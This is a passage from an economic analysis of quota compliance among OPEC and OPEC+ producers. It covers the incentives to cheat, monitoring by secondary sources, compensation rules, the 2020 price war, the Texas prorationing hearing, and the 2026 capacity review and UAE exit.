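In the ten-producer example, a member gained $11.6 million a day by cheating. *The Incentive to Cheat* (Griffin and Xiong, 1997) calculated the payoffs to OPEC members' strategies and concluded that the incentive to exceed quotas is much weaker than such examples suggest, because oil runs out and a country cannot save for later a barrel it sells above its quota today.

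Suppose the cheating country could otherwise have sold its extra barrels for the same $68 each in twenty years. If its government discounts future income at 5 percent a year, that later sale is worth about $26 a barrel today, and the gain from cheating falls to about $6.5 million a day. If it discounts at 10 percent, the later sale is worth only $10 a barrel, and the gain is still about $9.6 million a day. Countries that want money sooner therefore have more reason to cheat.

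Griffin and Xiong also concluded that punishing cheats is Saudi Arabia's best strategy whatever the others do. Evidence that it does so is thin. Dibooglu and AlGudhea tested whether earlier cheating by other members helped to predict Saudi overproduction and found no significant link. In their simulations, Saudi Arabia overproduced in response only to an unusually large burst of cheating, which fits Griffin and Neilson's account of Saudi policy after 1985. Their data begin in January 1986, after Saudi Arabia had started its price war, so they miss the cheating that provoked it.

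The same study found that cheating normally kept a fairly stable relation to the oil price. When cheating fell below its usual level for a given price, about 35 percent of the gap closed each month, but when it rose above that level, only about 8 percent did. At those rates, half of the gap closes in under two months when cheating is unusually low and in almost nine when it is unusually high.

OPEC as a whole tended to go over its quotas when the price of oil fell and under them when it rose, probably because its members' governments had budgets to meet. A government that needs $60 million a day has to sell 2 million barrels at $30, but 3 million at $20. But Libya, Nigeria, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates ended up above their quotas whether the price had risen or fallen, and Indonesia and Venezuela ended up below theirs.

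Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad (2017), in *On quota violations of OPEC members*, seem to contradict this. Using quarterly data from 1995 to 2007, they conclude that quotas limit members' production in bad times, but that capacity limits it in good times, when members are already pumping nearly all they can. Both findings can be true, because OPEC cuts quotas when the price falls, and a country that makes only half of its cut is both cheating more and producing less.

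Spare capacity gives a member the means to cheat. In the model used by Ghoddusi and colleagues, it also helps a member bargain for a larger quota, so governments have a reason to build wells that they must leave idle to stay within their quotas. Ibrahim and Omoteso (2022), in *Cheating behaviour among OPEC member-states and oil price fairness and stability*, likewise found that spare capacity was the main cause of cheating between 2000 and 2012. They found no significant direct effect of cheating on the oil price.

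Evidence is mixed on whether small producers cheat more than large ones. They have more incentive to, since they lose less when the price falls, and Financial Tribune's *OPEC Clout Fading* reports Rastad as saying that they do. Between 1995 and 2007, Qatar exceeded its quota by about 18.5 percent on average and Saudi Arabia by about 3 percent. But Dibooglu and AlGudhea found no difference between small and large producers. In their figures, the worst offender was the Emirates, a fairly large producer, while Indonesia, a smaller one, usually stayed under its quota. Size probably matters less than whether a country can increase production.

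Members also tend to cheat at the same time, as *A Non-Linear Analysis of the Nature of Quota Violations* found for nine of them. They may be copying or punishing one another, or OPEC may have cut all their quotas at once, which puts every member that is slow to reduce output over its limit in the same month.

### The OPEC+ years

Since 2016 OPEC's members have coordinated their output with Russia and other exporters as OPEC+. Statistical work on this period is still sparse. In *Misperceptions of OPEC Capability and Behavior*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kemp and Van Doren (2023) side with Colgan's view of OPEC as a political club. They cite the inconclusive academic evidence, the cheating and the lack of enforcement. An article in the institute's magazine, *Regulation* (2023), extended the comparison of output with quotas to 2017–2022, but this comparison cannot show what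 members would have produced without quotas.

Comparing the combined output of OPEC+ countries with their combined target can be misleading. S&P Global's *OPEC trims crude output in Dec* (2025) estimates that countries with quotas produced just 23,000 barrels a day above their combined target in December 2024, because the nine OPEC members were 283,000 over and their allies were 260,000 under. Argus' *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) reports that, by OPEC's count, six of the countries that had exceeded their targets did so by an average of 252,000 barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025.

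Some of the countries with the highest compliance scores are having trouble producing oil. In October 2025 Equatorial Guinea produced about 50,000 barrels a day against a quota of 70,000, and Petroleum Economist's *OPEC nears output targets amid unsolved riddles* (2025) lists its compliance as 129 percent. Kazakhstan, which had repeatedly exceeded its quota, met it in December 2025 because drone attacks on an export terminal had forced it to cut production, according to Petroleum Economist's *OPEC's discipline sets tone for 2026* (2026).

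Raising a quota is more informative, because a country that the old limit was holding back should then produce more. OPEC+ began to undo its cuts in April 2025 and pledged to add nearly 960,000 barrels a day. Petroleum Economist's *OPEC+'s extra barrels mostly made of paper* reported that output had risen by only 160,000. Some countries were already producing above their old quotas, and others had little capacity to add. Several had also promised to make up for earlier overproduction, which may have kept some oil off the market. But the old quotas were probably not holding back most of the 960,000 barrels.

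## How OPEC+ monitored its quotas, 2016 to 2025

OPEC+ dates from 10 December 2016, when ministers from 24 oil-producing countries agreed on a Declaration of Cooperation in Vienna. Ten days earlier, OPEC's members had decided to cut output by 1.2 million barrels a day from January 2017. Eleven other countries, of which Russia was by far the largest producer, promised to cut another 558,000. Both cuts were to last six months, and ministers could extend them. The declaration, printed in OPEC's *Declaration of Cooperation* (2018), provided for a monitoring committee but no penalties.

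### From the baseline to the compliance rate

For most OPEC members the baseline was their output in October 2016, and they agreed to produce about 4.5 percent less. Ministers made exceptions where they had to, as the Reuters analyst John Kemp described at the time. Angola used September, because maintenance had lowered its October output. Iran used 3.975 million barrels a day, its output in mid-2005. After a cut of 178,000 from that level, it could still produce about 107,000 more than it was producing. Libya and Nigeria, where fighting had disrupted production, had no limit. The countries outside OPEC could cut "voluntarily or through managed decline", so those with ageing fields could count declines that would have happened anyway as cuts.

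Iraq objected to the way OPEC measured its output. It said it had produced 4.775 million barrels a day in September 2016, while the outside estimates that OPEC used came to 4.455 million, according to RANE's *OPEC Oil Output Continues to Rise* (2016). A 4.5 percent cut would have left Iraq with about 4.56 million barrels a day on its own figure but only 4.25 million on OPEC's. Iraqi officials invited journalists to Baghdad and showed them production figures for each field. S&P Global Platts' *OPEC October Output Surged to New Record of 33.54 Mil. Barrels* (2016) suggested the officials were counting some oil from the Kurdistan region twice. Iraq eventually accepted a baseline taken from the outside estimates.

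Eight years later Iraq made the opposite complaint, saying it had produced less than its quota of about 4 million barrels a day in September 2024, while outside estimates put its output at 4.2 to 4.25 million, according to Energy Connects' *Iraq Says It Pumped Below OPEC+ Oil Production Quota Last Month*. A government benefits from a high estimate when OPEC+ is setting the baseline, but from a low one once the quota is in force.

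Each month OPEC's secretariat averaged production estimates from several outside organisations, which it called secondary sources. These sources could work without governments' permission, unlike the accountants OPEC hired in the 1980s, who needed governments to open their books. The averages went to the monitoring committee, which at first consisted of ministers from Algeria, Kuwait, Venezuela, Oman and Russia. At the end of 2017 Saudi Arabia took over as chair, with Russia as co-chair. The committee could only recommend a change of policy to a full meeting of OPEC+, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ JMMC sees no need to expedite return of output*.

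The committee announced a compliance rate for the whole group, which it called "conformity". When the promised cuts were small, small errors in the output estimates could change this rate substantially. OPEC's *Voluntary production adjustments* (2019) lists Russia's baseline for the 2019 quotas as 11.421 million barrels a day and its required cut as 230,000, or 2 percent. An error of 1 percent in the estimate of Russian output would have moved Russia's compliance rate by about 50 percentage points.

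The group's compliance rate averaged 107 percent in the first year and reached 129 percent in December 2017, according to SweetCrudeReports (2018). Some countries can exceed their quotas even when the group's rate is that high, because lost output from other countries' failing fields offsets the excess.

### Disputes over the secondary sources

In March 2022 OPEC+ stopped using production estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 31 industrialised countries and gets more of its money from the United States than from any other member. It kept using estimates from S&P Global Platts, IHS Markit, Argus, Energy Intelligence and the US government's Energy Information Administration, and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, according to S&P Global (2022).

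OPEC+ officials said the IEA was biased towards the United States. They complained that it had raised its estimate of world demand by almost 800,000 barrels a day, which strengthened the case for OPEC+ to produce more, and that it had exaggerated how much Russian oil Western sanctions would remove from the market. They also resented its advice that investment in new oil and gas fields should stop for the world to meet its climate goals. The IEA replied that its analysis was politically neutral, according to Hart Energy's *Saudi Arabia Leads OPEC+ Decision to Drop IEA Data*. Few of these complaints concerned the IEA's main job for OPEC+, estimating how much each country had produced.

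In February 2025 OPEC+ also dropped Rystad and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) and replaced them with Kpler, OilX and ESAI. President Trump had just returned to office and was calling on OPEC to produce more. An OPEC+ source denied a political motive and said the EIA had not been supplying the information OPEC+ needed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (2025).

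Changing one source usually has little effect on the average. At one point before the United Arab Emirates left OPEC, the secondary sources put its output at 3.39 million barrels a day and the IEA put it at 3.64 million, according to Rigzone's *UAE Tells OPEC Its Oil Production Surged Last Month*. If eight sources average 3.39 million, adding the IEA as a ninth raises the average by about 28,000 barrels a day.

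More seriously, all the estimates may be wrong. According to S&P Global, some analysts in 2024 thought the Emirates was exceeding its quota by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, though others disagreed. If the excess was that large, the country overproduced in about a month as much as OPEC later asked it to offset over fifteen months.

Countries can also dispute what the sources should count. The IEA's estimate put Saudi Arabia above its quota in June 2025, but included about 450,000 barrels a day that had gone into storage. The Saudi energy ministry asked the sources to report "supply to market" instead, which would have put the country within its quota, according to EnterpriseAM. The Saudis had moved some of this oil to Egypt during a regional conflict, so they had a reason other than cheating. But oil stored abroad can reach buyers within days, and a quota on sales would let a country build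 up stocks without limit.

### How a country repays its excess

OPEC+ added compensation to the system in June 2020. A country that exceeds its quota must later produce less than its quota until it has made up the difference. For example, a country that produces 100,000 barrels a day above its quota for six months, or about 18 million barrels in total, can compensate by producing 50,000 barrels a day below its quota for twelve months.

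OPEC's figures for these debts are confusing because they add up monthly overproduction in barrels a day. A country that exceeds its quota by 100,000 barrels a day for six months is listed as owing "600,000 barrels a day", although this is not a daily rate. Multiplying the total by about 30, the number of days in a month, gives a rough number of barrels. In July 2025 six countries owed a combined 4.779 million on this measure, or about 145 million barrels.

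Later production cuts offset the extra barrels but barely punish the country for cheating. In the example, the country sells 18 million extra barrels at $80 and receives $1.44 billion. It then sells 18 million fewer barrels, on average about nine months later. If the price is still $80, it gains the use of the money in the meantime, worth $54 million at 5 percent annual interest. If the price has fallen to $70, it gains another $180 million. The country loses only if the price has risen enough to outweigh the interest.

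A rise in quotas makes it even easier to compensate for past overproduction. If the country's quota goes up by 50,000 barrels a day during the twelve months of compensation, it can make up for its earlier excess by producing exactly its old quota.

OPEC+ also cannot force any country to make up for overproduction. "The implementation will be self-imposed," the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said when ministers introduced the rule requiring it. S&P Global's *OPEC+ giving Iraq benefit of doubt on quota compliance* (2020) observed that the group had no means of enforcement beyond peer pressure.

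### The price war of March 2020

Ministers introduced compensation after the worst breakdown in the alliance's history. In February 2020 the coronavirus cut oil demand in China by about a fifth, and Saudi Arabia asked for an early meeting to reduce supply, but Russia refused. On 5 March OPEC's ministers agreed to cut 1 million barrels a day until the end of the year, provided that Russia and the other allies cut 500,000. These cuts would have added to the 1.7 million already in force.

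The next day the Russian energy minister, Alexander Novak, offered only to extend the existing cuts to the end of June. He was annoyed that OPEC had left the decision to him, according to S&P Global (2020). The talks failed, so all quotas would lapse at the end of the month.

Russia's reasons went beyond the virus. Its government thought OPEC+ had been propping up the price for American shale producers, who were outside the agreement and kept expanding while Russian companies left wells idle. Russia was no longer willing to make room for them. It was also angry about American sanctions on a Russian gas pipeline to Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How Putin spurned the Saudis to start a war on America’s shale* (2020).

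Saudi Arabia immediately cut its export prices and announced that it would raise output to a record 12.3 million barrels a day, from 9.69 million in February. On 9 March Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell by 24 percent to $34.36. In a statement to the International Monetary Fund, OPEC (2020) said the price was below $20 by late March, the lowest in nearly 18 years.

The Saudis had far more to lose than in 1985, when their exports had already collapsed. If they had exported all their oil, 9.69 million barrels a day at $50, Brent's price on 5 March, would have earned them $485 million a day. Selling 12.3 million barrels a day at $20 would have earned $246 million. Much of the loss came from the virus, but the Saudis made it worse by flooding the market.

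On 12 April 2020 OPEC+ agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, 7.7 million for the rest of the year, and 5.8 million from January 2021 to April 2022. Most countries used their October 2018 output as a baseline, but Saudi Arabia and Russia each used a baseline of 11 million barrels a day, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *OPEC+ agrees massive deal to cut oil output* (2020). Saudi Arabia had produced 10.633 million in October 2018, 367,000 less than its baseline. The equal figure looks more like a political settlement between the two rivals than a measurement of their output.

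### Texas considers prorationing again

The crash also revived interest in the Texas system. In March OPEC's secretary general invited Ryan Sitton, one of the three Texas railroad commissioners, to the group's summer meeting in Vienna (Carroll, Smith and Adams-Heard, 2020, *OPEC secretary general invites Texas RRC’s Sitton to Vienna meeting*). On 30 March two Texas oil companies, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the commission to limit production, which it had not done since 1972.

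The Railroad Commission of Texas still had the power to limit oil production. Texas law counted oil produced beyond "reasonable market demand" as waste, and required the commission to act if it found waste at a hearing. In *Commissioner Ryan Sitton Statement* (2020), Sitton said that anyone who disliked this duty should ask the legislature to change the law.

The commission's online hearing on 14 April lasted ten hours, with more than 50 speakers and over 20,000 viewers. In *Proration Hearing*, Pioneer's chief executive, Sheffield (2020), proposed a temporary cut of 1 million barrels a day, about a fifth of Texas output. He argued that OPEC+ was unlikely to keep holding back oil if the United States contributed nothing, and that without a common rule, small producers would be the first to lose access to buyers. He also said OPEC had played Texas's old role in the world market since the 1970s.

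The main industry associations opposed him. The Texas Oil & Gas Association said that companies were already reducing output and that the government should not pick winners. The American Petroleum Institute's chief economist objected that prorationing would mainly restrict the most efficient wells, as it had in the 1960s.

Sitton drafted an order for a 20 percent cut, to last until world demand recovered to 85 million barrels a day. It would have taken effect only if other states and countries cut 4 million barrels a day, and it exempted operators producing less than 1,000 barrels a day. The commission's chairman, Wayne Christian, contacted other states and countries and found them unwilling to cut then, according to Baker McKenzie's *Impressions from the Texas Railroad Commission’s historic 5 May 2020 decision*. The third commissioner, Christi Craddick, wanted the state attorney general's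 opinion on whether an order could legally exempt small operators and marginal wells.

On 20 April the price of American crude for delivery in May fell below zero for the first time, because traders feared they would have nowhere to store it. Christian and Craddick still voted on 5 May to dismiss the companies' request. In the Railroad Commission of Texas' announcement, *Christian Votes No on Proration* (2020), Christian said that companies rather than the government should decide how much to cut. Sitton voted against dismissal because his colleagues had not tried to determine whether waste was occurring.

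Texas had the legal authority over producers that OPEC has always lacked, but much less influence over the oil price than it once had. It supplied about 5 percent of the world's oil, so a 20 percent cut would have removed 1 percent of world supply. Texas producers would have borne the whole cost of a benefit shared by producers everywhere. In the 1950s and 1960s other oil states and federal import limits had helped protect the Texas price. In 2020 Sitton sought similar help abroad, but the most he could do was make his offer conditional on getting it.

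### Compliance after the April agreement

OPEC+ made 87 percent of its promised cut in May 2020, the first month of the cut, according to Energy Connects' *OPEC sees a high-level of compliance in May*. Iraq missed its quota most conspicuously, producing 4.21 million barrels a day by its own account against a quota of 3.59 million. It had made about 42 percent of its promised cut, measured from its October 2018 output of 4.653 million.

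In June Angola, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Nigeria promised that between July and September they would make up for having produced above their quotas. Ministers made continuing the whole agreement conditional on full compliance and compensation, according to World Pipelines' *The 11th OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting concludes* (2020). This gave the other countries some leverage over the four, because the price might have returned to its April level if the agreement had collapsed.

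The group's compliance rate rose to 107 percent in June, when Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kuwait cut almost 1.2 million barrels a day more than they had promised. If OPEC counted those extra cuts, the rate would have been about 95 percent without them. The rate was 102 percent in August and 101 percent in October. By then countries had made up for 768,000 barrels a day of earlier overproduction on OPEC's cumulative measure, and the group had delivered 99.5 percent of its promised cuts since May, according to Shana's *JMMC Reaffirms Commitment to Full Conformity* (2020). Some countries still needed more time, and OPEC+ extended their deadline from September to December.

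This is the best compliance record of any large cut by OPEC or OPEC+, but the quotas were not the only reason for it. The consultancy IHS Markit told the Texas hearing that demand would fall by 22 million barrels a day in the second quarter, and that the world could not store the surplus if producers did not cut output. Many wells would therefore have had to close even without quotas. The lack of storage explains compliance in May and June better than in October, when demand had partly recovered and countries could have sold more. The memory of the price war probably helped, and so did the Saudis' willingness to cut more than their share.

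### Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia

From 2022, OPEC+ agreed in several steps to new cuts that reached 5.85 million barrels a day. Iraq's average output fell from 4.44 million barrels a day in 2022 to 4.29 million in 2023 and 4.20 million in 2024, according to MECEI's *Iraq plans to reduce its oil exports to comply with production cuts* (2025). By then its quota had fallen further, to 4 million. Russia's output in 2022 is a poor measure of how well it complied with its quota, because war and sanctions affected how much it could sell.

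OPEC's latest account of compensation debts starts in January 2024. The table uses its cumulative measure.

| Country | Excess, January–June 2024 | Still to repay, April 2025 | Still to repay, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1,184,000 | 1,934,000 | 614,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 620,000 | 1,299,000 | 3,488,000 |
| Russia | 480,000 | 691,000 | Not listed |

The 2024 figures come from S&P Global (2024), the April 2025 figures from Interfax's *OPEC+ countries must compensate 4.57 bpd of excess oil output* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Shafaq News (2026).

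In July 2024 the three countries promised to offset all their overproduction by September 2025. Iraq and Kazakhstan missed their targets in the first month. Iraq had pledged to produce 70,000 barrels a day below its quota but produced 250,000 above it, according to MEES. Kazakhstan had pledged to produce 18,000 below its quota, but its cumulative excess grew by 79,000, according to Interfax's *OPEC Secretariat receives updated compensation plans from Iraq and Kazakhstan* (2024). By April 2025 the final deadline had moved to June 2026.

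The plans issued that April failed too. Seven countries had 4.573 million of overproduction to offset, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers issue new compensation plans* (2025), and they promised to offset 1.031 million of it from April to June. That would have left about 3.5 million at the end of June, but by the end of July the total had grown to 4.779 million. Argus reported that the new schedule left most of the cuts needed to offset it until 2026.

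Iraq's compliance improved during 2025. In April it produced 3.94 million barrels a day, about 70,000 below its formal quota. Its compensation plan required it to produce about 120,000 below the quota, so it made a little over half of the planned cut, based on figures in Argus Media (2025). Its quota then began to rise, which let it make up for past overproduction without cutting output as deeply. By February 2026 it had reduced the amount it still had to make up by about two-thirds.

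Iraq's government could not control some of the country's excess production. Oil from the semi-autonomous Kurdistan region counts towards the national quota, but Baghdad has little say over how much the region produces. In mid-2025 an Iraqi official put Kurdish output at about 200,000 barrels a day, roughly the amount by which Iraq had exceeded its quota in early 2024.

Kazakhstan had a similar problem on a larger scale. Foreign companies lead the consortia that run its three biggest fields, Tengiz, Kashagan and Karachaganak. These companies have invested tens of billions of dollars under long-term contracts and want to recover that money by producing as much as they can. The government can negotiate with them, but if it orders them to produce less, it risks a legal dispute and the loss of future investment. In February 2025 Kazakhstan's output jumped by 270,000 barrels a day after an expansion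 of Tengiz, where the American company Chevron leads the consortium, according to S&P Global's *OPEC+ output surges ahead of plans to ease voluntary cuts from Q2* (2025).

If Kazakhstan's government spares the fields that foreign companies run, its other fields have to bear the whole cut, as the prorated wells did in Texas. OPEC's members faced a similar difficulty in 1965, when foreign companies ran most of their fields. But Kazakhstan knew about the Tengiz expansion years in advance and still accepted a quota that left no room for it.

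By February 2026 Kazakhstan still had to offset about 105 million barrels of past overproduction. To do so by June, it would have had to produce about 580,000 barrels a day below its quota for six months. Russia was no longer on the list of countries with overproduction to offset, which suggests that it had offset its smaller excess.

### Why OPEC+ raised output faster in 2025

OPEC+ had planned to restore 2.2 million barrels a day in monthly steps of 138,000 from April 2025 to September 2026. Instead, eight countries raised their combined quota by 411,000 barrels a day, equal to three monthly steps, in each of May, June and July. They did this even though the price of Brent had fallen from $83 in January to about $71 in March.

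Argus called overproduction the "driving force" behind the decision to raise output. On this view, Saudi Arabia and its allies were letting the price fall to punish Iraq and Kazakhstan, as the Saudis had punished other members in 1985. Shafaq News' *Iraq scales back oil output under OPEC+ compliance push* (2025) attributed the increases to a growing interest in market share, as competition intensified and forecasters expected demand to grow.

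The same increase can serve both purposes. As in 1986, a country with spare capacity can make up for a lower price by selling more, but a country already producing at capacity earns less.

If OPEC+ raised quotas mainly to punish overproducers, it should have kept raising them until they complied. Yet it suspended the increases for the first quarter of 2026, citing seasonally weak demand, even though Kazakhstan's overproduction debt almost trebled between April 2025 and February 2026. Iraq's compliance improved, but it had started to improve before the large increases began. Higher quotas also rewarded overproducers by bringing some of their excess output within quota.

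The desire for market share therefore explains the policy as a whole better than frustration with Kazakhstan and Iraq does, although that frustration may well have determined when the policy started. Countries that were holding back the most oil had little reason to continue while others ignored their limits. They also wanted future quotas to reflect how much they could produce, and OPEC+ ordered an independent review of each country's capacity before setting baselines for 2027.

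## The 2026 capacity review and the exit of the United Arab Emirates

By 2025 many OPEC+ baselines poorly reflected what countries could produce. Most dated from October 2018, and some countries' fields had since declined by as much as 8 percent a year. A country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day but a capacity of only 1.8 million could promise to cut 100,000 without producing any less, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*. In October 2025, 12 of the 18 countries with quotas were producing less than they were allowed, according to *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* (Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova, 2025). The richer Gulf states, by contrast, complained that their baselines were too low, because they had paid for new wells that the baselines did not fully count.

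OPEC+ had already tried to fix this. It brought in three consultancies and planned new baselines for 2025, but disagreements among its members delayed the change to 2026 and then to 2027, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities* (2025). On 30 November 2025 ministers approved a procedure that would set each country's baseline from 2027 at its maximum sustainable capacity, as estimated by outside engineers.

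### What the engineers measure

OPEC defines this capacity as the average amount of crude oil a country can bring on within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). A field that produces 1 million barrels a day but closes for 30 days of maintenance each year counts as about 918,000 barrels a day. The definition is stricter than the International Energy Agency's, which requires a country to sustain the output only for "an extended period".

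OPEC+ chose DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consultancy, to assess 19 of the 22 member countries. The consultancy had audited Saudi Aramco's reserves before Aramco sold shares in 2019. The firm's engineers look at the age and condition of wells, the pressure in each reservoir, approved projects and drilling plans. Russia, Iran and Venezuela were under American sanctions and objected to an American firm. OPEC+ planned to hire an Indian company for Russia and Venezuela, while Iran chose to use its average output from August to October 2026.

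Iran made that choice before the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Its baseline will now be based on months of war, but this matters little while OPEC+ exempts Iran from quotas.

The consultants were to finish by September 2026, and ministers were to approve the results in November. Each member's quota would then be the same percentage of its capacity, according to EnterpriseAM's *Opec+’s new capacity audit, explained*. OPEC+ would repeat the exercise every year.

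A country that rejects the consultants' estimate of its capacity can hold further talks with them, but OPEC+ has announced no independent body to settle disputes, whereas Texas well owners who disliked their allowables could go to court. Disputes in OPEC+ go back to the ministers, although the estimates were meant to end their bargaining over baselines.

### What a barrel of capacity is worth

If quotas were 85 percent of capacity, a country that persuaded the others to accept an extra 500,000 barrels a day of capacity would gain 425,000 barrels a day of quota, worth about $12.4 billion a year at $80 a barrel. OPEC+ has not chosen a percentage, but 85 is realistic, since the group's output in August 2025 was about 89 percent of the International Energy Agency's estimate of its capacity.

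Much of the quota a country gains by raising its accepted capacity would come from other members. Suppose OPEC+ countries can produce 40 million barrels a day and want to limit output to 34 million, or 85 percent of capacity. If one country raises its accepted capacity from 5.0 to 5.5 million, the total becomes 40.5 million, and the same limit allows each country about 84 percent of its capacity. The country that raised its figure gains about 367,000 barrels a day of quota, and the others together lose the same amount. A member with 10 million of capacity loses about 105,000.

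A country can raise its figure honestly by drilling more wells. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as an advantage of the process, which he said "rewards those who invest". But the reward depends on what other countries do. If all the countries in the example expand their capacity by 10 percent while the market still needs only 34 million barrels a day, the percentage falls from 85 to 77, no quota changes, and they will all have paid for wells that stand idle. PE Media Network warns of such a capacity race, and of a price crash if members then use the new wells. The Gulf states could best afford the race because their oil is cheap to produce, while Nigeria and Kazakhstan need more money and time to expand.

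A country can also exaggerate its capacity, and because the assessment considers planned drilling, governments have a reason to submit ambitious plans. Outside engineers make this harder than it was in the 1980s, when governments raised their declared reserves without any such check, and a yearly review can reveal that planned wells were never drilled. But as Lawler and colleagues point out, OPEC+ had not pumped freely for more than five years, so nobody had recent evidence of how much its members could produce. A government could prove its figure by producing at full capacity for a year, but that would break its quota.

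The new baseline still has one clear advantage over one based on past output, which rewarded Venezuela for overproducing in 1998. A country gains less by exceeding its quota if engineers would have counted its wells toward its baseline anyway.

### Why the Emirates left

No member had a better claim to a higher baseline than the United Arab Emirates. Its production capacity rose from just under 4 million barrels a day in 2020 to 4.85 million by 2024, and the country aimed to reach 5 million by 2027, according to Flowers, Gelder and colleagues in *UAE’s exit rattles OPEC’s grip on the oil market*. It had committed $145 billion over ten years to maintaining and expanding production.

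The UAE's baseline had not kept up with its capacity. In 2021 the country blocked an OPEC+ deal in order to get a higher baseline, and the other members eventually agreed to raise it from 3.17 million to 3.5 million barrels a day, starting in May 2022. Further increases followed, but the UAE's quota for April 2026 was only 3.4 million barrels a day, about 70 percent of its capacity, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf.

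The Cipher Brief's *Why Abu Dhabi Walked Away from OPEC After Nearly 60 Years* cites a 2023 Baker Institute estimate that quotas cost the United Arab Emirates more than $50 billion a year. That looks too high as a measure of what the country could gain by leaving. Selling another 1.4 million barrels a day at $80 would bring in about $41 billion a year, but only if the price stayed the same. The extra oil is about 1.3 percent of world supply, so if a 10 percent change in price moves consumption by only 1 percent, the price would fall to about $70, and the Emirates would gain about $23 billion a year before production costs. The country had also recovered some of the lost income by exceeding its quota.

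A lower oil price would hurt the Emirates less than it would hurt most other members. The Emirates needs just under $50 a barrel to balance its budget, while Saudi Arabia needs close to $90, according to International Monetary Fund estimates in MEED's *UAE’s Opec departure fulfils multiple ends*. The two governments could therefore disagree about the right production limit even if they agreed about every member's capacity.

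On 28 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. In a statement printed in Gulf Today's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC* (2026), the country cited its national interest and the "even greater sacrifices" it had made for other members. The energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said the country wanted to be "unconstrained by any groups", according to DW.

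The Emirates' decision to leave during the capacity review is odd if the quota was its only grievance. At 85 percent of capacity, its quota would have been about 4.1 million barrels a day, 700,000 more than it had. Halabi, Itayim and Calik, writing for Argus, conclude that the country wanted flexibility more than a higher quota. Even the higher quota would have left more than 700,000 barrels a day of capacity idle. The government also had reason to doubt that the review would finish on time, since OPEC+ had already postponed new baselines twice.

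Political relations between the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had been worsening for years. The two countries disagreed over the wars in Yemen and Sudan and over relations with Israel, and Riyadh was competing with Dubai and Abu Dhabi for business. The Iran war strained relations further. Iran attacked the Emirates with thousands of drones and missiles and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. The Emirates wanted the Gulf states to reopen the strait by force, but Saudi Arabia preferred diplomacy, according to DW.

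The best evidence for a political motive is Halabi and colleagues' report that the Emirates was also considering suspending its membership of the Arab League and leaving the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, neither of which sets oil quotas.

The war also made leaving OPEC less risky. Leaving normally risks a price war, but in spring 2026 Saudi Arabia could not get enough oil out of the Gulf to start one. The Emirates could not immediately sell more oil either, because it had shut in almost 2 million barrels a day of offshore production. Brent was above $110 a barrel when the Emirates announced its exit, and the news hardly moved the price.

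The Emirates probably wanted to leave because of the quota dispute, and left that spring because of the war and the rift with Saudi Arabia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the UAE Walked Out on OPEC* gives more weight to geopolitics, but says the country probably would not have left without expecting an economic benefit.

### Qatar, Ecuador and Angola

Three smaller producers had left in the previous seven years. Qatar left in January 2019, saying it wanted to concentrate on natural gas, its main export. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and other neighbours had been boycotting it since 2017, so politics probably mattered too. Ecuador, which had first left in 1992 and later rejoined, left again in January 2020 because its government needed more income.

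Angola's exit is the closest precedent for the capacity dispute. Its output had been falling, and in 2023 OPEC+ reviewed members' capacity and gave it a lower target than it had asked for. Angola left in January 2024. It had little idle capacity, so leaving would not let it sell much more oil, but accepting the target would have meant publicly admitting that its output was in decline. Capacity reviews can therefore lead members to leave when their capacity is shrinking as well as when it is growing.

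All these countries could expect to keep selling at whatever price the remaining members supported. Like a member that cheats on its quota, a country that leaves can benefit from the others' restraint while producing more itself, but it does so openly, and OPEC+ can no longer ask it to compensate for overproduction.

The loss of the Emirates matters more to OPEC than the other three exits. The country had about 14 percent of OPEC's capacity and was one of only three members, with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, that usually kept substantial spare capacity. To remove as much oil from the market as before, OPEC will need Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to hold back more. Bousso (2026), in *UAE Exit Weakens OPEC, Raises Risk of Price War*, expects Gulf producers to rush for market share once the Iran war ends. Emirati sources told Argus that the country had no plan to flood the market.

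### Iraq rejects its assessment

*OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) puts the consultants' preliminary figure for Iraq at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq called too low. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) quotes Bloomberg, which put the assessment at 5.0 million and Iraq's own figure at 5.2 million. On 30 November Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy, Mohsen al-Mandalawi, said his country was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million.

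Some of these figures are capacities, and the last is a quota. The table shows, in millions of barrels a day, what each would imply if quotas were 85 percent of capacity.

| Figure | Capacity | Quota at 85 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment, as reported by Reuters | 4.9 | 4.17 |
| Assessment, as reported by Bloomberg | 5.0 | 4.25 |
| Iraq's own estimate | 5.2 | 4.42 |
| Al-Mandalawi's request | 6.94 (implied) | 5.9 |

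Iraq's quota in March 2026 was 4.27 million barrels a day. Setting it at 85 percent of either version of the assessment would have lowered it, which helps explain why Iraq objected to an estimate only 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day below its own. The request for 5.9 million exceeds even the capacity Iraq claims, so it was probably an opening bid or an allowance for future expansion.

Kazakhstan also said its assessment was too low. In March it had produced 1.92 million barrels a day against a target of 1.57 million. A higher baseline would have turned some of that excess into permitted output.

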